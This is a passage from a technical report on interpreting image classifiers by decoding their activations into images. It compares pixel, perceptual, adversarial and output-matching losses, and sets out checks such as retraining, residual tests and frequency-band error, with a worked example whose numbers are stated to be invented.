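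Schneider and Vlachos propose showing the autoencoder's image beside the one from the classifier. If both lack the same detail, the decoder or the size of the code may be responsible, so they attribute only the differences between the two images to the classifier. This check is useful but can mislead, as the stripe example shows. The autoencoder could store the position of the stripes and reproduce them, while the image from the classifier would be grey because the classifier discards the position. It would be wrong to infer from this difference that the classifier ignores the stripes.

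### Editing activations and decoding the result

Allakhverdov and colleagues also used their decoders to test the effect of changing the activations. They took 1,024 photographs, made copies with the red and blue channels swapped, and calculated a single rotation that best mapped the activations at each position in the originals to those in the copies. They then applied this rotation to the activations of new photographs. The decoded images had red and blue swapped, and looked nearly the same as images decoded from photographs in which the channels themselves had been swapped.

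This is good evidence that the encoder represents colour in a regular way, and it tests the decoder on an easily visible feature. Training with squared error strongly favours reproducing large areas of colour. If the decoder doesn't reproduce a pattern, editing that pattern in the activations could leave the picture unchanged even if the edit altered a classifier's output. In the stripe example, changing the activations from vertical to horizontal would produce the same grey square.

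To guard against errors by the decoder, Allakhverdov and colleagues check that its distortions cover a small area compared with the object that the edit affects. This check suits a colour swap, which affects the whole picture. But the decoder can lose a faint pattern even if it covers the whole picture, because the pattern's pixel values hardly vary.

### Low-variance features and the decoded decision

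None of these experiments is a complete demonstration, which would have to show in the same network that a low-variance feature changes some of the network's predictions, that the activations being decoded contain this feature, and that a squared-error decoder leaves it out.

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Model Inversion Attacks with Adversarial Examples*, come closest to the subject of this report. They trained decoders with squared error to reconstruct images from the class probabilities of face and digit classifiers, and asked why other classifiers often fail to recognise decoded faces that look right to people. They argue that the parts of an image that identify its class vary less than the rest, so a decoder can reduce its error faster by reproducing the rest. Their proof assumes this difference in variance and that the decoder can reproduce only a fixed number of pixels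 exactly.

To correct the imbalance, they added a penalty for decoded images that a classifier would not assign to the original class. They then tested whether a separate network could recognise the images. Guessing would be right 1% of the time for the 100 people and 20% of the time for the five digits.

| Decoder's training | Error, faces | Recognised, faces | Error, digits | Recognised, digits |
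|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error only | 0.203 | 12.4% | 0.882 | 72.5% |
| With the added penalty | 0.209 | 20.2% | 0.882 | 89.2% |

Decoded images with equal or nearly equal error can therefore differ a lot in how well another network recognises them. This agrees with the argument about variance but doesn't establish it, because Zhou and colleagues didn't isolate a low-variance feature that the squared-error decoder had dropped, or show that the original classifier had relied on one. In the digit experiment, the decoder learned only from the digits 5 to 9 and then had to draw 0 to 4. Without the penalty, its 3s tended to look like 8s, which is a visible error of shape.

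The recognition rate also depends heavily on which network is used to measure it. One network recognised 7.4% of the faces from the squared-error decoder, and another recognised 25.4% of the same faces. The penalty may also add patterns that help a classifier recognise a face but were not in the original photograph. In a version that also trained on adversarial images, a small four-layer network recognised 29.5% of the faces when the penalty came from a ResNet, and 65.7% when it came from a network with the same four-layer architecture. Some of the improvement therefore seems specific to the kind of network that supplied the penalty.

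The separate steps of this argument have better support than the argument as a whole. Prach and Lampert showed that low-variance components can be enough to learn a classification task, and the linear proofs show why leaving them out adds little to a decoder's squared error. Wang, Wu and colleagues chose eight CIFAR-10 images on which a trained network follows patterns that people can hardly see. No experiment has yet shown that a squared-error decoder removed the low-variance feature behind a particular network's decision, so that remains an inference from these results.

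## Comparisons of other training losses, and how to check a decoded image

Squared error penalizes a decoder only slightly for leaving out a faint pattern, so researchers have tried training decoders with other losses. Some losses compare a network's activations instead of pixels, some reward images that look real, and some reward images that produce the same classifier output as the original. Each can recover something that squared error leaves out, but each can also give a good score to an image that misleads the viewer.

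### Matching a network's activations

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016), in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, pass the original x and the decoded image x̂ through a fixed network C, the comparator, and penalise the difference between the activations:

L_feat = ‖C(x̂) − C(x)‖²

This loss also leads to averaging, but of activations instead of pixels. The best output is the image whose comparator activations are closest to their average over all the images that fit. If the comparator responds to the orientation of stripes but not their position, the decoder can draw them at full contrast without penalty.

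On its own the loss works badly, because many unnatural images produce the same activations as a photograph. Dosovitskiy and Brox therefore add squared pixel error and a reward for realism:

L = λ_feat L_feat + λ_adv L_adv + λ_img L_img

Without the realism term, their images looked very noisy. *MEIcoder* (2025) reconstructs images from the activity of neurons in the brain. Losses based on pretrained networks similarly produced fine-grained artifacts and also made training unstable, so it uses a measure of local image structure instead.

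The table compares ways of inverting AlexNet's first fully connected layer. An error of 100% is the average distance between two different photographs.

| Method | Pixel error | Activation error |
|---|---|---|
| Search by Mahendran and Vedaldi | 80% | 19% |
| Decoder, squared pixel error only | 46% | 79% |
| Decoder, combined loss, AlexNet as comparator | 55% | 48% |
| Decoder, combined loss, comparator trained on video | 51% | 57% |

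The decoder trained on pixels alone has the lowest pixel error. But AlexNet's activations for its images are, on average, 79% as far from the original's as those for an unrelated photograph. Dosovitskiy and Brox also repeatedly encoded and decoded the same image. The pictures quickly drifted from the original with the pixel loss, but changed little over several rounds with the combined loss.

Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, turned this idea into a standard measure called LPIPS:

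d(x, x̂) = Σ_l (1/(H_l W_l)) Σ_{h,w} ‖w_l ⊙ (y^l_{hw} − ŷ^l_{hw})‖²

Here y^l_{hw} and ŷ^l_{hw} are the activations of the two images at layer l and position (h, w), scaled to length 1. H_l W_l is the number of positions, and w_l weights each channel of the layer. The dataset has 484,000 human judgments, most of them about which of two distorted patches looks closer to an original. Squared error matched human judgments 63.2% of the time, compared with 67.0% to 68.9% for three classifiers with no tuning. People agreed with one another 73.9% of the time, so the classifiers closed about a third to a half of the gap between squared error and human agreement.

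LPIPS then fits the channel weights to the human judgments. This fitting doesn't reward a large weight on a channel that responds only to patterns people can't see, so LPIPS may do little to preserve such patterns, even if a classifier depends on them.

More generally, a loss computed from another network preserves what its features represent. Dosovitskiy and Brox's autoencoders corrupted fine details, such as a flower's petals and a ship's sails, when the comparator was AlexNet, and lost the exact colours when the comparator had been trained to ignore colour changes. *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) found a similar dependence when training a decoder for generated video. LPIPS improved two standard quality scores more, while a loss based on the encoder DINO improved a score computed from DINO features more. A score computed from the same network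 as the loss is therefore a poor test of what the loss preserves.

### Rewarding realism

Teterwak and colleagues trained their decoder with an adversarial loss. In its simplest form, the decoder minimizes

L_adv = −log D(x̂)

where D(x̂) is the probability the discriminator gives that the decoded image is a real photograph. *Super-Resolution in The Right Latent Space* (2026), a study of enlarging photographs, explains why this helps. LPIPS, like pixel losses, favours a blurry average where the input doesn't determine the detail, but the adversarial loss is low for any completion with realistic texture.

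When Dosovitskiy and Brox trained with pixel error and realism but no comparator, the images were sharp but did not show the objects in the originals. Any natural-looking picture that roughly matched the blurry prediction scored well.

Decoders for current encoders usually combine all these losses. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, keep encoders such as DINOv2 and SigLIP2 fixed and train the decoder with

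L = L1 + LPIPS + 0.75 · λ · L_adv

where L1 is the absolute pixel difference and λ balances the gradients of the terms. They judge the results mainly by rFID, which compares the statistics of a network's activations over all the reconstructions with those over all the originals. Lower is better. Their DINOv2 decoder scored 0.49, ahead of the 0.62 of SD-VAE, a widely used autoencoder, and they conclude that these encoders retain enough low-level detail for decoding.

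But rFID compares collections of images, not each image with its own original. *DecQ* (2026) reports similar rFID for Zheng and colleagues' decoder (0.69) and SD-VAE (0.61), but their PSNR is 19.1 and 26.9 decibels respectively, which means the first has about six times the squared error of the second. A good rFID therefore doesn't show that a particular decoded image has the right details.

How well rFID indicates class information also varies. Paul and colleagues found that rFID and classification accuracy improved together as one tokenizer used more tokens. Zhao and colleagues compared different tokenizers by running fixed task networks on the decoded images. They found that rFID tracked performance less closely than two measures computed from the codes.

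*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) gives a way to identify details that a decoder must guess. In one example, the researchers changed buildings in a high-resolution image from good condition to bad. Both versions looked realistic and the change almost vanished at low resolution, so no decoder could determine from the low-resolution image which was right. Removing a group of houses did alter the low-resolution image, so a decoder consistent with its input has to draw something like them. Similarly, if editing a detail in a photograph leaves a classifier's activations unchanged, a decoder using those activations can only guess that detail.

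### Matching the classifier's answer

A decoder can also learn to produce images that get the original answer. If p_c(x) is the probability the classifier gives to class c, the loss is

L_out = −Σ_c p_c(x) log p_c(x̂)

*Restyling Unsupervised Concept Based Interpretable Networks with Generative Models* (2024) uses a term of this kind to make reconstructions include more of what the classifier responds to. In *Improving Compositionality of Neural Networks by Decoding Representations to Inputs*, Wu, Goodman and Ermon (2021) point out that the classifier may label a good reconstruction differently from the original, and add a term that rewards the correct label. They train the classifier together with the decoder. This barely affects accuracy, but the decoded images then describe a different network from the one ordinary training would produce.

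Schneider and Vlachos leave the classifier fixed. Their loss mixes squared error with the classifier's error on the decoded image, measured against the true label:

L = (1 − α) · Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)² + α · classification error

The table gives their results for one network on pictures of clothing. The last column is the accuracy of a new classifier trained on the decoded images.

| α | Pixel error | New classifier's accuracy |
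|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.49 | 88.2% |
| 0.9 | 8.35 | 90.1% |
| 0.999 | 25.4 | 90.3% |
| 1 | 285.5 | 90.3% |

At α = 0.9, the pixel error is only 11% higher than with squared error alone, and accuracy is about two points higher. At α = 1, the original classifier's error is practically zero and the new classifier does as well as ever, but people can't recognise the clothes, and you couldn't tell that from either classifier's results.

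Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting Neural Networks*, show that a network can confidently assign an image to a class it doesn't resemble. Starting from a random image, they adjust the pixels until the network outputs the probabilities they chose. They did this with two vision transformers, one of them DINOv3, that recognised handwritten digits with 95.7% and 99.8% accuracy. The resulting images look like noise, yet the networks give the chosen digit a probability of at least 0.9.

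Their second method works backwards through a network's layers and adds random changes from each layer's null space, the set of changes to the layer's input that leave its output the same. A single layer that turns the 784 pixel values of a digit into 10 class scores has a null space of at least 774 dimensions. The images for a one-layer network still looked somewhat like digits, but those for deeper networks did not.

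A decoder that must also keep squared error low can't return pure noise, but it can add a faint pattern to a good-looking picture. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) found such a pattern in maps that a network had made from aerial photographs. Training required a second network to recover the original photograph from the map. The second network reproduced black dots on a white roof even where the map showed plain grey, because the first had encoded them in variations too faint to notice. Adding noise to the map with a standard deviation of about 3 units out of 256 disrupted the recovery almost as much as stronger noise did, and JPEG compression destroyed it.

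Simple countermeasures have had limited success. *High-Fidelity and Arbitrary Face Editing* (2021) tried flipping, recolouring and distorting the images during training, but the network still hid information. Adding noise helped somewhat, but the images still lacked detail.

A loss computed by a network may therefore keep a feature in the decoded image without making it visible, so a check of the image has to test both whether the feature is present and whether it is visible.

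### Agreement and retraining

The first step in checking decoded images is to compare the classifier's answers on them with its answers on the originals. In the test by Teterwak and colleagues, the answers matched for only about half of the correctly classified photographs. Low agreement may mean that the decoded images lack the pattern the classifier relies on. It may also mean that the evidence for the class is still there, but the classifier handles the images badly because it has never seen this kind of blur.

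Training a new classifier on decoded images and testing it on decoded images it has not seen can separate these possibilities. Wang, Oramas and Tuytelaars ran a similar test with a smoothing filter instead of a decoder. Their network told real faces from artificial ones with 99.97% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 50% on smoothed images, which is no better than guessing. A network trained on smoothed images reached 98.57%. The filter had therefore kept nearly all the information needed for the task, although the first network could not use it.

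Wang, Oramas and Tuytelaars think the fall to 50% confirms that the first network relied mainly on fine detail. They may be right, but unfamiliarity with smooth images could explain part of the fall. As in other retraining experiments, the second network may also have learned different cues.

The clothing pictures show the same gap between old and new classifiers. When the decoder was trained with squared error alone, the original classifier's loss on the decoded images was 4.4, worse than the 2.3 it would get by giving all ten classes equal probability. Yet a new classifier labelled 88.2% of them correctly. Schneider and Vlachos also decoded the activations of an untrained network with an accuracy of 10%. A new classifier trained on those images reached 85%, so the activations contained information that the untrained network could not turn into correct answers.

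A new classifier can also find information that an old one misses. In *Unsupervised Robust Disentangling of Latent Characteristics for Image Synthesis* (2019), an encoder learned to hide information from the classifier used in its training, but a separately trained classifier could still detect it. Poor accuracy after retraining is therefore better evidence of missing information than low agreement is.

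### The residual

The residual is what the decoder left out:

r = x − x̂

The residual r = x − x̂ can be tested by adding it to ẑ, the decoded image of a photograph from another class. If the classifier's prediction for ẑ + r switches to the class of x, the residual carries evidence that the classifier responds to. Adding r to x̂ would test nothing, because it restores the original exactly. A useful control is a scrambled residual, which has the same power at every spatial frequency but with the waves in random positions. If the scrambled residual switches the prediction just as often, the effect does not depend on any particular pattern.

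*Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders* (2024) gives reason to expect class signals in residuals. It studies images altered with faint patterns linked to their class, so that networks trained on them learn the patterns instead of the objects. When the autoencoder's code had little capacity, most of the added pattern stayed in the residual. *DXAI* (2024) trains a network to make a related split, dividing an image into a part that any class could share and a part distinctive of its class.

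If the classifier's answer doesn't switch, the residual may still contain the class signal, because a pattern may work only in its original surroundings. Chu and colleagues took the faint change to a map that encoded an added tree and added it to an entirely different map. The reconstructed photograph did not always show the tree and sometimes contained artifacts. A switch is also ambiguous, because the residual includes parts of visible outlines that the decoder blurred. Repeating the test with only the fine or only the coarse part of the residual helps show which part matters.

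### Error by frequency band

Because a single PSNR figure mostly reflects coarse patterns, two ratios for each band of spatial frequencies are more useful:

error = Σ |F(x) − F(x̂)|² / Σ |F(x)|²

power = Σ |F(x̂)|² / Σ |F(x)|²

F(x) records the strength and position of each wave in the image. The sums run over all waves in the band and all test images.

| What the decoder does in the band | Error | Power |
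|---|---|---|
| Reproduces it exactly | 0 | 1 |
| Leaves it blank | 1 | 0 |
| Draws the right amount of detail in unrelated positions | 2 | 1 |

The power spectrum alone can't distinguish the first row from the last. *"Principal Components" Enable A New Language of Images* (2025) reports that its reconstructions have nearly the same power spectrum as the original, regardless of how many tokens the decoder receives. A matching spectrum shows that the reconstructions contain the right amount of fine detail, but not that the detail is correct.

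For an ideal squared-error decoder, error and power add up to 1 in every band. A different total means the decoder has not reached the conditional mean. A total of 1 doesn't prove that it has, because a decoder that leaves the band blank also gets 1.

### Asking people

The last test is to show people the decoded images alone, ask them to name the class, and compare their answers with those given for the originals. In a related study by Schneider and Vlachos, 59 people, most unfamiliar with deep learning, compared pictures of clothing with their decoded versions. Of the 295 answers, 66% mentioned overall shape and 24% mentioned pattern or texture. The researchers judged 2% incorrect. One participant wrote that losing the patterns and the zipper had turned a sweater into a shirt.

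These people saw both pictures, so the study measured how well they noticed differences rather than whether they could identify the class from the decoded image.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a classifier identifies four species of wood from photographs of boards and is right 96% of the time. The species differ mainly in their fine grain. People who have studied labelled examples are right 80% of the time on the original photographs, and guessing would be right 25% of the time. The numbers in this example and its table are invented.

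| Decoder | Same answer as for original | New classifier's accuracy | Residual switches answer | Fine band: error, power | People correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late layer, squared error | 41% | 45% | 72% | 0.96, 0.04 | 38% |
| Early layer, squared error | 52% | 93% | 9% | 0.30, 0.70 | 76% |
| Late layer, adversarial loss added | 43% | 46% | 55% | 1.90, 0.95 | 37% |
| Late layer, output matching added | 97% | 95% | 61% | 0.99, 0.07 | 38% |

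Scrambled residuals switch the answer 8% of the time.

When a decoder is trained with squared error on a late layer, the decoded image lacks the grain. The new classifier also does badly on decoded images, and the residual contains a pattern that changes the original classifier's answer, so unfamiliar blur can't fully explain why the original classifier does badly.

With an early layer, agreement is also low, but the decoded image keeps nearly all the information. Both the new classifier and people can use it, and the residual has no more effect than a scrambled one. These results suggest that the original classifier handles blur badly.

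The adversarial loss produces crisp images of boards with invented grain. The images have almost as much fine detail as the originals, but an error near 2 shows that this detail is mostly unrelated to the detail in the originals, and neither people nor the new classifier can identify the species from it.

Output matching passes the first two tests easily, but people do no better with its images than with those from plain squared error. The decoded images must contain a pattern that identifies the species but that people can't see. The error in the fine band is still about 1 and the residual still switches the answer, so this pattern isn't the original grain. A researcher who had measured only agreement would have judged this decoder the best of the four.

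If every test gave a good result, the decoded image would visibly contain enough evidence for the same answer. The original answer could still have depended on something else in the photograph.

### Four causes of a missing feature

When a viewer can't find a feature in a decoded image, the network may have discarded it, the decoder may have averaged it away, the decoder may never have learned to reproduce it, or the feature may be in the image but invisible. Two further tests help separate these causes. One is a probe trained to detect the feature from the activations. The other is a second decoder trained to reproduce only the frequency band that contains the feature, with that band rescaled so that small variations count as much as large ones.

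| Cause | Probe on the activations | Decoder for that band alone | New classifier on decoded images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network discarded it | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Decoder averaged it | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| Decoder never learned it | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
| Present but invisible | Succeeds | Either | Succeeds, though people fail |

A failed test is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a larger probe or decoder might have succeeded.

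Whether the network has discarded a feature depends on the layer. *DecQ* adds information from intermediate layers of a fixed encoder, which raises the PSNR from 19.1 to 22.8 decibels and cuts the squared error by more than half. *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) combines layers without retraining the encoder, and gets its best reconstructions with 23 layers. A classifier may also use a pattern in an early layer and pass on only its effect on the class scores, so a pattern missing from a late layer may still have affected the decision.

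If the decoder averaged the feature, another decoder that produces a different image each time can show which details the activations don't determine. For the boards, it might draw the grain of the right species every time but put the lines in different places.

A decoder may be too small to learn a feature. In *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders*, enlarging the decoder from 85 million to 300 million parameters raised the PSNR from 27.6 to 29.3 decibels, and a further increase to 450 million added only 0.4. This levelling off suggests that size no longer limits the overall error, but a larger decoder could still begin to reproduce a faint pattern with almost no effect on PSNR.

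Noise during training may also explain why a decoded image lacks a detail. Decoders built for image generators often learn from activations with added noise, so that they tolerate a generator's small errors. *Rethinking the Reconstruction-Generation Gap in Representation Autoencoders* (2026) describes baseline decoders trained with noise whose standard deviation varies between 0 and 0.8. The noise can hide small differences between activations, which prevents the decoder from learning what they mean. Someone who used such a decoder to study a classifier might wrongly conclude that the classifier had discarded the detail.

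Exaggerating the contrast within small areas of a decoded image can reveal an invisible pattern. When Chu and colleagues did this to their maps, areas that had looked blank were full of fine variation. Another test is to add noise of a few units per pixel to both the original and decoded images. If the classifier's answers change with much less noise for the decoded images, they depend on a fainter pattern than its answers for the originals.
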